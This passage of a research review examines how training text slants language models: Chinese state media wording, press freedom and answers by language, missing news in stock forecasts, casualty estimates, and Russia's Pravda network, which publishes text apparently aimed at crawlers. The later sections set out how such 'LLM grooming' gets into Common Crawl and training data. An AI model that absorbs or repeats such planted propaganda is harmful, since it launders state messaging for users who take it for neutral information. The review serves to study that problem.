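| Claude 3 Opus | 88.2% |

The larger model from each company showed the bigger gap. For questions about Russia and North Korea, the judges preferred the Chinese answer between 53.5% and 77.8% of the time, depending on the model, but there was no clear pattern for Britain and the United States. This difference would make sense if the models had learned from Chinese state media, which also defends friendly authoritarian governments.

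An LLM judge may be biased, particularly when it scores its own answers, as two of these did. To correct for this, the researchers had three people label a sample of the pairs and used the majority labels to adjust the estimates statistically. The results hardly changed. This and the nine human raters' verdict on GPT-3.5 make it unlikely that bias in the judges created the gap.

These comparisons measure which answer is more favourable, but not by how much. A model whose Chinese answers were always slightly more favourable would score 100%. They also can't show which answer is closer to the truth, because English-language text has its own slants.

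### Questions from real users

Researchers' questions about dictators and rubber stamps may not resemble what people ask. Waight and colleagues therefore used WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT models, and took 822 Chinese-language prompts that mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. All the commercial models they tested again gave more favourable answers in Chinese than in English.

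WildChat's users agreed to share their conversations in return for free access, so they may not be typical. After a referee raised this, the researchers added 130 questions from Baidu Zhidao and Zhihu, two Chinese question-and-answer sites, and found the same pattern.

Prompts about Chinese politics seem to be a small part of chatbot use. The researchers' figures, based on a hand-checked sample, imply that about 1.7% of the Chinese-language conversations in WildChat began with one. Nearly half of those prompts asked the model to write something, often for school or work, and about 30% asked for information or an opinion. The written pieces may matter as much as the answers, since other people may read them without knowing that a chatbot wrote them.

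Other researchers had found that models' political answers depend on the language of the question. The referee who criticised the Llama experiment listed several of these studies and doubted that the experiment added much. In *Political Biases and Inconsistencies in Bilingual GPT Models* (2024), Zhou and Zhang found that GPT models were less consistent between English and Chinese on Chinese politics than on American politics. In *The Silence of the LLMs* (2025), Urman and Makhortykh compared three chatbots in Russian, Ukrainian and English and found large differences in how often they withheld political information or made false claims.

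Waight and colleagues replied that those findings agree with their own comparison of languages, and that their work adds the link to state media. They also disputed that the result was obvious. Models share many weights across languages, and post-training affects all of them, so a developer's efforts in English might have cancelled out the influence of Chinese state media.

### Press freedom and answers in 37 other countries

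If state control of the media causes the gap in Chinese, similar gaps should appear in the languages of other countries without a free press. To test this, the researchers needed languages spoken mostly in one country, unlike Spanish, where a corpus mixes news from many countries. They found 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of their national language, including Turkey, Vietnam, Pakistan, Japan, Poland and Norway.

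The researchers asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus roughly 134 questions about each country, in the national language and in English. LLM judges then chose the answer more favourable to the country. The researchers measured press freedom with the Reporters Without Borders index.

The less free a country's press, the more often the models answered more favourably in its national language than in the other language. For the countries with the freest press, the Claude models' answers were about equally favourable in both languages, while the GPT models' answers were somewhat less favourable in the national language.

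Several checks support this result. The pattern largely disappeared when the researchers asked about the United States and China in the same languages, although answers in the languages of less free countries were somewhat more favourable to China. Models are therefore not simply more positive in, say, Turkmen. The original pattern held when the researchers replaced English with Spanish or Chinese as the comparison language, except for Claude 3 Sonnet with Chinese. Other measures of media freedom, suggested by a referee, gave similar results.

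The differences were much smaller for questions about individual politicians, even though the CulturaX search found a lot of state wording in documents about leaders. Waight and colleagues suggest that Claude models avoid judging political figures. The questions also covered opposition politicians, whom state media are unlikely to praise, so the effects on answers about leaders and opposition politicians may partly cancel out.

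The study still shows only a correlation across 37 countries. Countries without a free press tend to differ from other countries in wealth, in how much text they publish online and in how well models handle their languages. Besides government control, the index covers factors such as journalists' safety and economic conditions.

To test the effect of language apart from political opinion, researchers in a smaller study asked three models, in the languages of 59 countries, at what age children should receive particular vaccine doses. The models mostly gave the American schedule, whatever the language. Where a country's own schedule differed, the models were more likely to give it the larger the share of the language's speakers who lived there. For GPT-4o, the estimated chance rose from about 8% for a country with 60% of its language's speakers to almost 17% for one with 98%. This suggests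 that a government's standard text can influence answers in its own language even when nobody is censoring the alternatives, though American text had far more influence here.

### National feeling, censorship and post-training

The main rival explanation for the language gap is that people who write in Chinese tend to think better of China than people who write in English do. A model could learn that difference without training on government-scripted text. The Llama experiment suggests this explanation is partly right, because general Chinese web text also made the model somewhat more favourable to the government. Scripted news had a larger effect, but it is unknown how much each contributes to the gap in a commercial model.

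The comparison between countries is the best evidence that national feeling isn't the whole explanation. If people everywhere wrote more warmly about their own country, models should favour Norway in Norwegian and Finland in Finnish, and on the whole they don't. However, this could be because newspapers in free countries criticise their own governments at length. Waight and colleagues cite research suggesting that competition between media outlets increases negative news. In that case, the pattern would come from both critical reporting in free countries and praise in unfree ones. The media would still be the cause, but state-written text would be only part of it. Loaiza and colleagues' finding that models underrate press freedom most in the freest countries is consistent with this explanation.

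Ordinary Chinese opinion is also hard to separate from state control, because people in China write under censorship. Two of the researchers, Eddie Yang and Margaret Roberts, had examined this in *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (2021), a forerunner of the *Nature* paper. They trained one set of word vectors on Baidu Baike, a censored Chinese encyclopedia, and another on Chinese-language Wikipedia, which China blocks. The two sets associated terms such as "democracy" with different adjectives. Removing text can therefore affect what a program learns, just as adding text can. It also leaves gaps in coverage, such as missing bad news about Chinese companies.

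Post-training could also explain the gap between English and Chinese answers. If a company does most of its post-training in English, it may correct a favourable slant in English answers and leave more of it in Chinese ones. The gap would then depend on the company's choices as well as on the corpus. In the Llama experiment, the effect was weaker after Chinese post-training, which is consistent with this explanation, but the researchers could not examine how OpenAI or Anthropic trained their models.

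There is strong evidence that state-coordinated text is in open corpora, that commercial models have seen some of it, and that training a model on it can change the model's answers. Commercial models also answer more favourably about China when asked in Chinese, but nobody has directly shown how much of that difference comes from state media. Measuring this would require pretraining a large model with and without the text, the same expensive test needed for partisan news. Even then, it would be hard to find all the text that state control has influenced.

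### Newer models and their home countries

The original audits used models from 2023 and 2024, and Waight and colleagues have repeated parts of them with models from 2026 on a companion website. Messing (2026), who is one of the seven researchers and built the site, reports that every current model they tested still gave more pro-government answers about Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. Across 38 countries, the margin by which the models' answers were more favourable in the national language tended to be larger where the press was less free (the correlation with press freedom was −0.89).

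That is a very strong correlation, since −1 would mean that the countries lie exactly on a downward-sloping straight line. It measures how consistently the gap follows press freedom, but not how large the gap is. Like the original, it compares countries, so it has the same possible confounders.

The newer models also completed far more of the memorised phrases than the older ones. Larger models generally memorise more of everything, so this doesn't necessarily mean their training data contains more state media. Messing concludes that two years of progress in capability and safety have not removed the underlying problem.

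A model's country of origin also affects its answers. *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (Guey and colleagues, 2025) tested models on questions about tensions between the United States and China, in two languages and with opposite framings. American models mostly took pro-American positions and Chinese models strongly pro-Chinese ones. Several models reversed their position when the language or the framing changed.

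That study can't separate the effect of the training data from the effects of post-training or government regulation, because a Chinese company's model may differ from an American one in all three. Comparing one model's answers in two languages avoids this problem, since the developer is the same. But the difference between developers can be very large. In Waight and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-R1, from a Chinese company, gave more pro-Chinese answers than GPT-4o to 99% of the questions.

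Messing also had an LLM judge compare the answers of nine current models in pairs, separately for each language. The results went into a Bradley–Terry model, which gives every language model a score *s* so that

*P*(model *i* is more favourable than model *j*) = *s*ᵢ / (*s*ᵢ + *s*ⱼ)

DeepSeek V4 Pro ranked most favourable to China in both English and Chinese. In a few English answers that Messing checked, it used official phrases such as "whole-process people's democracy". For users who ask in English, the choice of model may therefore matter more than state media in American companies' training data.

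### Government text without its source

Someone who reads a Xinhua article can see who published it and allow for that. If a chatbot repeats the same claim in its own words, the user doesn't see the publisher and may take the answer for a neutral summary. Waight and colleagues call this laundering, because the government's message then looks like objective information. They cite other research showing that language models can persuade people, but did not test whether these answers changed anyone's mind.

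Some of the information about where state media wording came from is lost before training. Few of the matching pages are on known government or news sites, so even a reader who found the training document might not recognise the wording as official. A chatbot that cited its training documents would therefore only partly solve the problem.

The researchers expect an institution to have the most influence on models if it publishes a large share of the text on a subject, repeats the same phrasing, and writes in a language that is scarce in training corpora and spoken mainly in one country. Governments that control their media can meet the first two conditions more easily than most institutions. They can silence competing accounts, and their outlets can leave articles free for crawlers to collect because they don't depend on subscriptions. Many independent newspapers, as described earlier, are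 restricting crawlers' access instead.

Waight and colleagues believe that the influence so far has been unintentional, because the Chinese government wrote these articles for human readers. They worry that governments will now publish text intended to influence language models, as some campaigns already appear to do.

A company could make a model's answers match across languages by secretly translating every question into English before the model answers it. The researchers warn that this would only hide the state text's influence from anyone comparing answers in two languages, because the text would still be in the training corpus.

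## Missing news and wrong estimates: Chinese companies and casualties of war

Gaps in news coverage can make a model's estimates wrong. For example, if bad news about a company appears only in newspapers that are scarce in the training corpus, the model may forecast too high a share price. Such gaps are common for Chinese companies. The slides for *When LLMs Go Abroad* (Wang, Cao and Yi, 2026) give the example of Hubei Wuchangyu, a company listed in Shanghai. China's securities regulator sent it a letter about improperly recorded revenue and misleading annual reports. A search of Chinese coverage found many articles on the violations, while a search of foreign coverage found one generic article that didn't mention them.

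### Two models and the same 4,978 companies

*When LLMs Go Abroad* (Cao, Wang and Yi, 2026) compared ChatGPT 4.1, an American model, with DeepSeek R1, a Chinese one, on 4,978 companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen. The researchers gave each model a company's name and stock code and told it to act as a financial analyst without using current online data. Each model forecast the company's share price and earnings per share (profit divided by the number of shares) for 31 December 2024. It also wrote a short description of the company, and the researchers scored the description's tone with a dictionary of positive and negative financial words. Both models' training data ended in mid-2024, so neither could have learned the outcomes.

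ChatGPT was more optimistic on all three measures.

| Measure | ChatGPT minus DeepSeek | Size of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Share price | 2.42 yuan | 12.5% of the average actual price |
| Earnings per share | 0.40 yuan | 68% of average actual earnings |
| Tone of the description | 0.11 | about 0.4 standard deviations |

ChatGPT was also less accurate than DeepSeek, with an average error 12.3% larger for prices and 67.8% larger for earnings. Shanghai's main share index rose 12.9% in the second half of 2024, which should have favoured ChatGPT, the more optimistic model, so a falling market can't explain its larger errors.

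DeepSeek's price forecasts were about right on average. The study's figures imply that they averaged 19.6 yuan, compared with 19.3 for the actual prices and 22.0 for ChatGPT's forecasts. For individual companies, both models were far off. Discussing the study at an investment forum in June 2026, Bohui Zhang of the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, calculated that DeepSeek's average price error was 8.83 yuan, or more than 40% of the average forecast (Zhang 2026, *When LLMs Go Abroad*). He asked whether such forecasts are reliable at all.

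The same calculation for earnings gives DeepSeek an average error of 2.67 yuan per share. That is hard to reconcile with forecasts that averaged 0.97 yuan and actual earnings that averaged about 0.59, so the 67.8% figure may be unreliable.

### Does the gap follow the news?

Cao and colleagues used two news databases to count articles about each company from June 2022 to June 2024. The average company had 26.9 articles in Chinese media and 1.7 in US media. For negative articles, the averages were 14.6 and 0.8. The researchers measured each company's coverage gap as

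gap = (*C* − *U*) / (*C* + *U*)

Here *C* and *U* are the numbers of negative articles in Chinese and US media. If Chinese outlets published nine negative articles and US outlets published one, the gap is 0.8. It is 1 if all the negative articles are from Chinese media, and 0 if the numbers are equal or there are no articles. The researchers calculated a second gap from positive articles in the same way.

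They then estimated how the difference between the two models' forecasts varied with each gap. Their results imply these differences, in yuan:

| ChatGPT minus DeepSeek | Gap of 0 | Gap of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Price, by gap in negative news | 0.31 | 3.02 |
| Price, by gap in positive news | 4.43 | −0.69 |
| Earnings, by gap in negative news | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| Earnings, by gap in positive news | 0.47 | 0.30 |

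The price forecasts fit the theory well. ChatGPT forecast much higher prices than DeepSeek when bad news appeared only in Chinese media, and slightly lower prices when good news appeared only there. This counts against the idea that ChatGPT is optimistic about all Chinese companies. It also means that predicting the direction of such a bias requires knowing which news is missing.

The evidence is weaker for the other two measures, earnings forecasts and tone. Cao and colleagues write that ChatGPT's earnings forecasts also become relatively pessimistic when good news is missing, but their figures imply that these forecasts stay 0.30 yuan above DeepSeek's. They also combined positive and negative news into one measure. For companies whose coverage was, on balance, no more negative in China than in the United States, the price difference was no longer significant, but 83% of the earnings difference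 and 95% of the tone difference remained. Differences in coverage therefore seem to explain much of the gap in prices but little of the gaps in earnings forecasts and tone.

Two further comparisons support the link between excess optimism and missing information. Chinese companies that are also listed on a US exchange get more coverage in English, and ChatGPT's excess optimism about them was roughly 31% smaller for prices and 55% smaller for earnings. For 5,844 American companies, which both models could learn about from plentiful English text, the two models' forecasts did not differ significantly.

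A Chinese-sounding name alone does not seem to make ChatGPT more optimistic. The researchers asked both models about 100 invented companies with such names and found no significant difference, even though the estimates were precise enough to detect a gap as large as the original one.

Zhang wondered how invented companies could have the financial data that the analysis requires. Wang and colleagues partly answer this in their slides, where they explain that they renamed 100 real companies from the sample. Zhang also pointed out that if models can produce forecasts for companies that don't exist, their forecasts for real ones may not rest on much information about the company either. That is a good reason to distrust the individual forecasts, but it doesn't explain why the two models differ only for real Chinese companies.

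### Adding Chinese news to the question

In the most direct test, Cao and colleagues supplied the missing news by repeating the questions with summaries of all the Chinese articles about each company from the two-year period. ChatGPT's price forecasts fell by 3.2 yuan on average, DeepSeek's hardly changed, and the gap between the two models disappeared.

| ChatGPT minus DeepSeek | Without the news | With the news |
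|---|---|---|
| Share price (yuan) | 2.42 | −0.80, not significant |
| Earnings per share (yuan) | 0.40 | 0.02, not significant |
| Tone of the description | 0.11 | 0.01, not significant |

This result suggests that the gap came from information ChatGPT lacked rather than from how it processes information. Adding text to a question doesn't change a model's weights. If both models had learned the same facts, but post-training had made ChatGPT forecast more optimistically from them, it should therefore still have been more optimistic when both were given the same articles.

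Cao and colleagues go further and argue that the news was absent from ChatGPT's training corpus, not just weakly learned. They reason that if ChatGPT had learned the news weakly, its old expectations would have competed with the articles in the question, and part of the gap would have remained. This argument is less convincing, because detailed articles might outweigh anything ChatGPT had learned weakly in training.

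The test also doesn't rule out another cause for the high forecasts. The Chinese coverage was more negative than positive, so adding it might have lowered ChatGPT's forecasts regardless of why they were too high. Adding equally negative articles from the US press would have been a useful comparison.

Two details of the results are odd. DeepSeek's average price forecast changed by only 0.002 yuan, even though the model received about 27 news summaries for a typical company. The researchers take this as a sign that DeepSeek had already learned the news, but even a well-informed forecaster would probably revise some forecasts after rereading two years of articles. The two tables on tone disagree. One shows almost no remaining difference between ChatGPT and DeepSeek, while the other implies that ChatGPT's descriptions became much more negative than DeepSeek's.

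Letting both models search the web helped less than the selected summaries did. Cao and colleagues suggest this is because search results vary in relevance. Searching shrank the gaps by 78% for prices, 74% for earnings and 44% for tone, but all three remained significant. Asking in Mandarin reduced the gaps by roughly a third, although models tend to give more favourable answers about China's government in Chinese.

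### Other explanations and the effect on human analysts

Zhang found the evidence convincing overall but suggested that ChatGPT's forecasts might instead be less well calibrated for China because it has had less contact with Chinese users than DeepSeek. The invented companies are some evidence against this, since a general miscalibration should affect forecasts for them too.

He also noted that all the main forecasts date from mid-2024 and that the study compares only one American company's models with one Chinese company's. Other pairs might give different results. ChatGPT might even have the advantage for some Chinese companies, such as those under US sanctions, because English-language sources may report more about them.

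Cao and colleagues also looked for a similar pattern among human analysts by comparing US and Chinese brokerages' earnings forecasts for Chinese companies before and after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. The US-based analysts became more optimistic relative to the China-based ones, by 0.4% of the share price. The shift was larger for companies whose bad news appeared mainly in Chinese media, and smaller or reversed for companies whose good news appeared mainly there.

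This doesn't show that ChatGPT changed the analysts' forecasts. The researchers had no data on which analysts used it, and they call the evidence suggestive. China also lifted most of its strict COVID-19 controls within weeks of ChatGPT's release, which could have changed American expectations of Chinese companies. The researchers found no significant shift in forecasts for US companies, but that estimate is too imprecise to rule out a shift as large as the one for Chinese companies.

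### Airstrike deaths in two languages

GPT-3.5, now an outdated model, gave different estimates of war deaths depending on the language of the question. In *How user language affects conflict fatality estimates in ChatGPT*, Steinert and Kazenwadel (2025) randomly chose 50 Israeli airstrikes on Palestinians and 50 Turkish airstrikes on Kurds from a database of violent events. For each strike, they gave the model the date and place and asked how many people had died, 50 times in the attacker's language and 50 times in the language of the people attacked.

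They calculated the difference between Arabic and Hebrew answers as

difference = average of (*A* − *H*) / ((*A* + *H*) / 2)

Here *A* and *H* are the average death tolls that GPT-3.5 gave for one strike in Arabic and in Hebrew. By this formula, the estimates were 34% lower in Hebrew than in Arabic and 33% lower in Turkish than in Kurdish, with uncertainties of 11 and 12 percentage points respectively. The formula divides by the average of the two tolls, so a 34% difference corresponds, for example, to 83 deaths in Hebrew and 117 in Arabic, where the Hebrew figure is about 29% below the Arabic one.

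GPT-3.5 was also more likely to deny a strike or describe a different event when asked in the attacker's language. Steinert and Kazenwadel counted 50 such answers in Hebrew compared with seven in Arabic, and 52 in Turkish compared with none in Kurdish. Many of the Turkish answers described a 2021 event in which Kurdish militants killed 13 captives in a cave.

The estimates were higher in Arabic than in Hebrew, and higher in Kurdish than in Turkish. The amount of text in each language can't explain both results, because Arabic has far more speakers than Hebrew but Kurdish has far fewer than Turkish.

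To find the source of the difference, the researchers searched a news archive for reports published within three days of each strike. The death tolls in Arabic news matched those in the database, which draws largely on international media. GPT-3.5's estimates in both Arabic and Hebrew were higher than these tolls, but the Hebrew estimates were closer to them. Exaggeration by Arabic newspapers therefore can't explain the difference between the two languages.

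Steinert and Kazenwadel suggest that GPT-3.5 could not match a particular strike to its death toll, and instead gave figures from deadlier, more widely reported attacks or totals for a whole conflict. Such attacks probably get more coverage in the language of the people attacked, which would raise the estimates in that language. Missing coverage may explain the denials. The researchers found a Turkish report with a death toll for only one of the 50 Turkish strikes, and that report gave one death, while the database lists five.

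The archive had no Hebrew or Kurdish news, so the researchers couldn't compare coverage in the two languages of either conflict. They also didn't know which articles GPT-3.5 was trained on. So although the difference between languages is well documented for this model, its cause remains unclear.

The researchers repeated the test with GPT-4, which has also been superseded, on ten strikes from each conflict. The estimates were again higher in the languages of the people attacked. GPT-4 gave fewer evasive answers but also fewer exact figures.

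### Famous disasters and large companies

If models confuse ordinary events with famous ones, they may overestimate dangers that get a lot of coverage. There is recent evidence of this from tests with satellite images. In *Naming places makes AI models fabricate disaster damage*, Chen, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested 27 models, including current ones such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. They showed each model images taken before and after 43 disasters and asked whether a disaster had damaged any buildings. Some questions began with a sentence that named a place but did not mention a disaster.

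| Place named in the question | Reported damage in images of intact buildings | Reported damage in images of damaged buildings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4% | 68.5% |
| The place shown, where a disaster later struck | 12.6% | 72.7% |
| A place not known for disasters | 2.5% | 54.5% |

The first row needs no place name. The other two use the same images, so the name caused the difference. Adding the month and year of the disaster raised false alarms to 21.6%. In the last row, models made the opposite error, missing more real damage when the question named a place without a famous disaster. In a simulated rescue, models had one team to send to either an intact or a damaged site. They chose the intact site 10.6 percentage points more often when it was labeled with the disaster's location than with a place not known for disasters.

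The link with training text is less certain. The researchers used OLMo 2, whose corpus is public, to check whether models learn more about disasters that the corpus mentions more often. They found correlations of 0.57 and 0.59 for two sizes of the model. In ten open models, the effect of naming the place and date had a correlation of 0.55 with how well known a disaster was, but only 0.24 with how often web text mentions it.

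Recent disasters that the models didn't recognise provide better evidence. Giving open models the place and date of one of these disasters did not raise their false alarm rate, but pairing the same images with the place and date of a famous disaster raised it from 5.9% to 23.7%. This shows that the effect depends on what a model has learned. Chen and colleagues did not change any training data, so they could not show how much news coverage contributes to the effect.

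Models also reported more damage in places they associated with war. Open models shown undamaged homes in countries without recent major conflict reported damage in 19.3% of cases when they guessed that the image came from a conflict-affected country, and in 6.9% when they didn't. This comparison can't show whether the guess led to the damage report, because an image that looks damaged might lead a model to guess Ukraine. Naming countries in the question gave clearer evidence. Damage reports fell from 12.8% to 3.3% when the question named a country without recent major conflict, and rose to 15.0% when it named a different conflict-affected country from the one shown.

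The evidence that models overrate heavily reported companies is weaker. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Your AI, Not Your View*, gave six models equal numbers of arguments for buying and selling each of 427 large American stocks. They asked for a decision ten times per stock and calculated

strength of preference = |number of buys − number of sells| / 10

DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.86 for the largest quarter of the companies and 0.67 for the smallest. Four of the six models had significant differences between size groups, but GPT-4.1 and Mistral-24B did not. A score of 0.8 can mean nine buys and one sell or one buy and nine sells. The scores therefore show that models have firmer views on large companies, but they don't show whether those views are more favourable, although Lee and colleagues describe the overall pattern as a preference for large companies.

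*Uncovering Representation Bias for Investment Decisions in Open-Source Large Language Models* (Dimino, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) asked Qwen models which of two companies was the better investment. Across about 150 American companies, the models chose larger ones with more confidence. The models' confidence also rose with free cash flow, the cash a company has left after its expenses and investments, so some of the preference may reflect real financial strength. Both studies suggest that large companies appear more often in training text, but neither measured this.

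### Does step-by-step reasoning correct the error?

There is little evidence on whether longer reasoning helps, because none of these studies varied only how long a single model reasoned before answering. In principle, reasoning could help when the question contains the evidence. For example, a model that lists what is visible in an image may notice that the buildings are intact. But reasoning can't supply facts missing from the training data.

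In the main comparison, DeepSeek R1 reasoned before answering and ChatGPT 4.1 did not. Cao and colleagues also replaced ChatGPT 4.1 with ChatGPT-5 nano, a small model designed for step-by-step reasoning. It was still more optimistic than DeepSeek, by 1.66 yuan for prices and 0.18 yuan for earnings, so the difference in reasoning can't explain the whole gap. These gaps are 31% and 55% smaller than the original ones, but the cause of the reduction is unclear because the two ChatGPT models differ in more than reasoning.

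Chen and colleagues tried several ways to make models check the image before answering. Without these measures, naming the place and date raised false alarms by 14.5 percentage points. Asking models to list visible damage first reduced this effect by 5 points, but 1.5 points of that came from more false alarms in questions that named no place. Asking them to criticise and revise their answers also reduced the effect, but detection of real damage fell by 14.6 points. Telling them to use only visible evidence cut the effect to 3.3 points, but detection fell by 21.3 points. These measures worked partly by making models report less damage of any kind. The researchers set most models to little or no internal reasoning, so the results may not apply to models that reason at length.

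Supplying correct information did not fully solve this problem, although it seemed to for Chinese companies. Even when the question included the true percentage of damaged buildings, naming the place and date raised false alarms by 6.6 points. It may be easier to supply missing facts than to correct a strong association the model has already learned.

It is also unclear whether models use their reasoning to justify a learned slant. Lee and colleagues found that models often kept their initial preference for buying or selling a stock even after the researchers strengthened the opposing arguments. But they measured only the final choices, which can't show whether longer reasoning would have made the models more or less likely to keep that preference.

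## The Pravda network and other campaigns that write for crawlers

Some publishers deliberately fill gaps in news coverage. The Pravda network, a group of websites named after the Russian word for "truth", automatically republishes pro-Russian news aimed at more than 80 countries and regions. Few people read the sites, and many researchers believe their operators want language models to learn from them. This tactic, called LLM grooming, means publishing large amounts of slanted or false text online so that language models will absorb or cite it.

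### What the network publishes

Viginum, the French government's service against foreign digital interference, exposed the network in February 2024. Andreyeva's *Taming the Machines* says Viginum found 193 sites run by TigerWeb, a firm in Crimea. Viginum called the whole group Portal Kombat. Some of the sites target Ukraine and Russia. "Pravda" strictly refers to the rest, which target other countries and began with five domains.

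The Pravda network grew quickly. The American Sunlight Project's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025) counted 182 domains and subdomains. Many redirect to one another, leaving 97 distinct sites. Most target a country, but some target a language, an organisation such as NATO or a leader such as Emmanuel Macron. Other counts differ because researchers define the network differently. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, counted 150 sites, about 40 of them in Russian with names that refer to regions of Ukraine, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025).

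The network uses software to copy all its articles from Russian outlets such as RT, a state broadcaster, and TASS, a state news agency, and from pro-Russian channels on the messaging service Telegram. The software then translates them. The Chinese-language site for Taiwan, for example, spelled the BRICS group of countries "BRIKS", as a program would if it transliterated the Russian name.

The American Sunlight Project picked ten of the network's 97 sites at random and counted the articles each published in 48 hours. The counts ranged from 3 on the site for Guinea-Bissau to 1,112 on the Serbian-language site, and averaged 213.4. From these counts, the organisation estimated that the network publishes more than 3.6 million articles a year.

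That figure is rough, because the Serbian-language site supplied more than half of the articles in the sample. Without it, the same calculation gives about 2 million. The true figure could also be much higher, since the sample missed some of the busiest sites. The United States site published 3,474 articles in 48 hours, more than all ten sampled sites together. But these are counts of pages, and the same article often appears on many sites, so the number of different texts must be far smaller.

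The network's sites have few human readers. The site for the United States had 955 visits in December 2024, lasting 29 seconds on average. If it published at the January rate in December, it put out about 56 articles for every visit. The median Telegram channel linked from the sites had eight subscribers.

### Are language models the intended audience?

The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit group that studies disinformation, coined the term "LLM grooming" in its February 2025 report on the network. The group argued that the sites are nearly useless to people because they have no search function, pictures overlap the text, and scrolling sometimes fails. The operators do not seem to be trying to attract more readers, although other Russian operations have spent heavily on doing so. But they have optimised the pages for search engines, and they copy each article as widely as they can.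 The group concluded that the most likely audience is the crawlers that collect pages for search engines and training corpora. It added that the Pravda sites first appeared in February 2023, a few months after ChatGPT.

The group also considered two other motives. One is saturation, since more copies make it more likely that people will come across one, or that a news site or encyclopedia will cite one. The other relies on the illusory truth effect, people's tendency to believe a claim they have seen several times, particularly if it seems to come from separate sources. The group says all three motives could operate together.

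Much of the evidence fits saturation about as well as it fits LLM grooming. Search engine optimisation and mass copying were common long before chatbots, and clumsy pages may mean only that the operators spend little on them. The timing is also weaker evidence of grooming than it looks. *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X*, from the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, traces the wider network back to 2014. The method of copying Russian news onto dozens of sites may therefore be older than any model worth influencing.

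A public remark by John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, comes closer to a statement of intent. He told a conference there that pushing Russian narratives could change "worldwide AI", and The Decoder quotes him as saying that more diverse information "influences the training and the future AI". But researchers link Dougan to a different network, CopyCop, which Recorded Future (2025) describes as expanding into Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili. Portal Kombat has republished some of CopyCop's material, but Dougan wasn't describing TigerWeb's plans, so his remark shows only that someone in Russian propaganda circles had the idea of influencing AI.

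Leaked files show a similar aim at another Russian organisation. *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) describes 73 files from the Social Design Agency, a Moscow firm under US, British and EU sanctions. According to one planning document, on Germany, the project had created 200,000 web pages and had a target of "training" six AI platforms a month with edited articles. Another document proposes a copy of Wikipedia for Armenia, with pro-Russian passages inserted into the most-read pages.

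European officials and researchers thought the files were genuine, and the reporters used internet address records to confirm that 42 websites shown in them had existed. The plans are better evidence of what the agency wanted than of what it achieved, because an agency that reports to paying clients has a reason to exaggerate. Laine and Morozova (2024) describe a boast of "300 media outlets, 20 think tanks" in a video from an earlier leak. The Armenian proposal also included a promise of 5,000 visitors a day, so it was aimed at human readers too.

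Researchers have documented the behaviour of the Pravda network's sites well, but they have only inferred the network's purpose. DFRLab calls it "almost certain" that the operators want to shape models' responses, though none of these researchers cites a document or statement from TigerWeb expressing that aim. The inference is reasonable because a network with so few readers needs some other audience, but that audience could equally be search engines.

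### How much of it Common Crawl has archived

The Pravda network's text can influence a model through training only if it gets into a training corpus. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (April 2026), the most direct check so far, searched Common Crawl for the network's main English-language site. The archive held 37 of the site's pages in November 2024 and about 40,000 by November 2025.

DFRLab attributes this partly to how the operators set up the site. Its robots.txt file points crawlers to a sitemap, which makes it easy to collect articles in bulk. Ordinary news sites publish sitemaps for the same reason, so a sitemap alone is weak evidence of intent. DFRLab also thinks Common Crawl's software came to rate the site as more important. Even so, the site has been adding pages much faster than Common Crawl has archived them.

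Each release of Common Crawl has roughly two billion pages, so the share is at most

40,000 / 2,000,000,000 = 0.00002 = 0.002%

or one page in 50,000. This is an upper limit for the English site because the 40,000 appears to be a running total over many releases. If the pages had been spread evenly over twelve monthly releases, they would make up about one page in 600,000. The figure leaves out the network's sites in other languages.

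For comparison, Waight and colleagues found state-coordinated wording in 1.64% of Chinese-language documents. That share is about 800 times as large, although the count covers only one language and includes partial copies.

A small share of a dataset can still be a large share of its documents on one topic, as with Chinese state wording in documents about leaders and institutions. The Pravda pages might similarly dominate a data void, a topic on which reliable sources have published little, such as a minor Russian claim that no Western newspaper has rebutted. DFRLab didn't measure the network's share of any topic, though that share would be more informative than its share of the whole archive.

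Brandizzi reports a much larger count in *The Digital Poisoners*, after searching 29.1 billion Common Crawl documents for 306 domains associated with the network. Nearly 2 million documents from 2024 alone matched, even though the analysis included no English text. There is good reason to doubt that most of these are propaganda. The matches begin in 2013, before the network existed, and two thirds are in Ukrainian or Slovak. Unrelated newspapers in both languages have "Pravda" in their names, so the list of domains may have included some of them. Brandizzi also analysed the wording of the documents and classed only 2.68% as hardcore propaganda.

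Brandizzi also searched Nemotron, a filtered corpus from the chip company Nvidia, and found 30 matching documents per million in its high-quality part and 2 per million in its low-quality part. Brandizzi took this as a sign that filters struggle to catch subtle propaganda. But if many of the matching documents come from ordinary newspapers, a good filter would produce the same result.

### What Llama 3.1 could complete

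DFRLab then looked for signs that a model had learned from pages like these. It used the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, because post-training can hide what a model has memorised. It prompted the model with the opening sentence of an article, in a test similar to the one Waight and colleagues used for Chinese state media.

This could not work for the Pravda network, because Llama's training data ends in December 2023 and the network published most of its articles later. Even eleven months after that date, Common Crawl had only 37 pages from the English site, so the model had almost nothing to memorise. DFRLab therefore tested the model on other state-linked material. It notes that few large base models are publicly released and that this one is about two generations old.

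| Material | In Common Crawl | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Pravda network, English site | About 40,000 pages by November 2025 | No meaningful test possible |
| One RT article on "biolabs" | At least 17 copies from 2023 | Completed almost word for word |
| "Reliable Russian News" | Nearly 10,000 pages from 2023 | Not reproduced |
| Glassbridge news pages | Many pages, without the article text | Not reproduced |
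| Press releases on Glassbridge sites | Pages with full text | At least one completed almost word for word |

The RT article, from January 2023, repeated a false Kremlin story about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. The model completed it almost perfectly, so the article or a copy of it was very likely in the training text. DFRLab suggests that the 17 archived copies are the reason, but it had no comparison to establish this. Other sites may have reprinted the article, for example. DFRLab also doesn't report how many other RT articles it tried, so we can't tell from this result how much of RT's output the model memorised. A model that can recite an article may still answer a question about it correctly, because it has also learned from text that contradicts the article.

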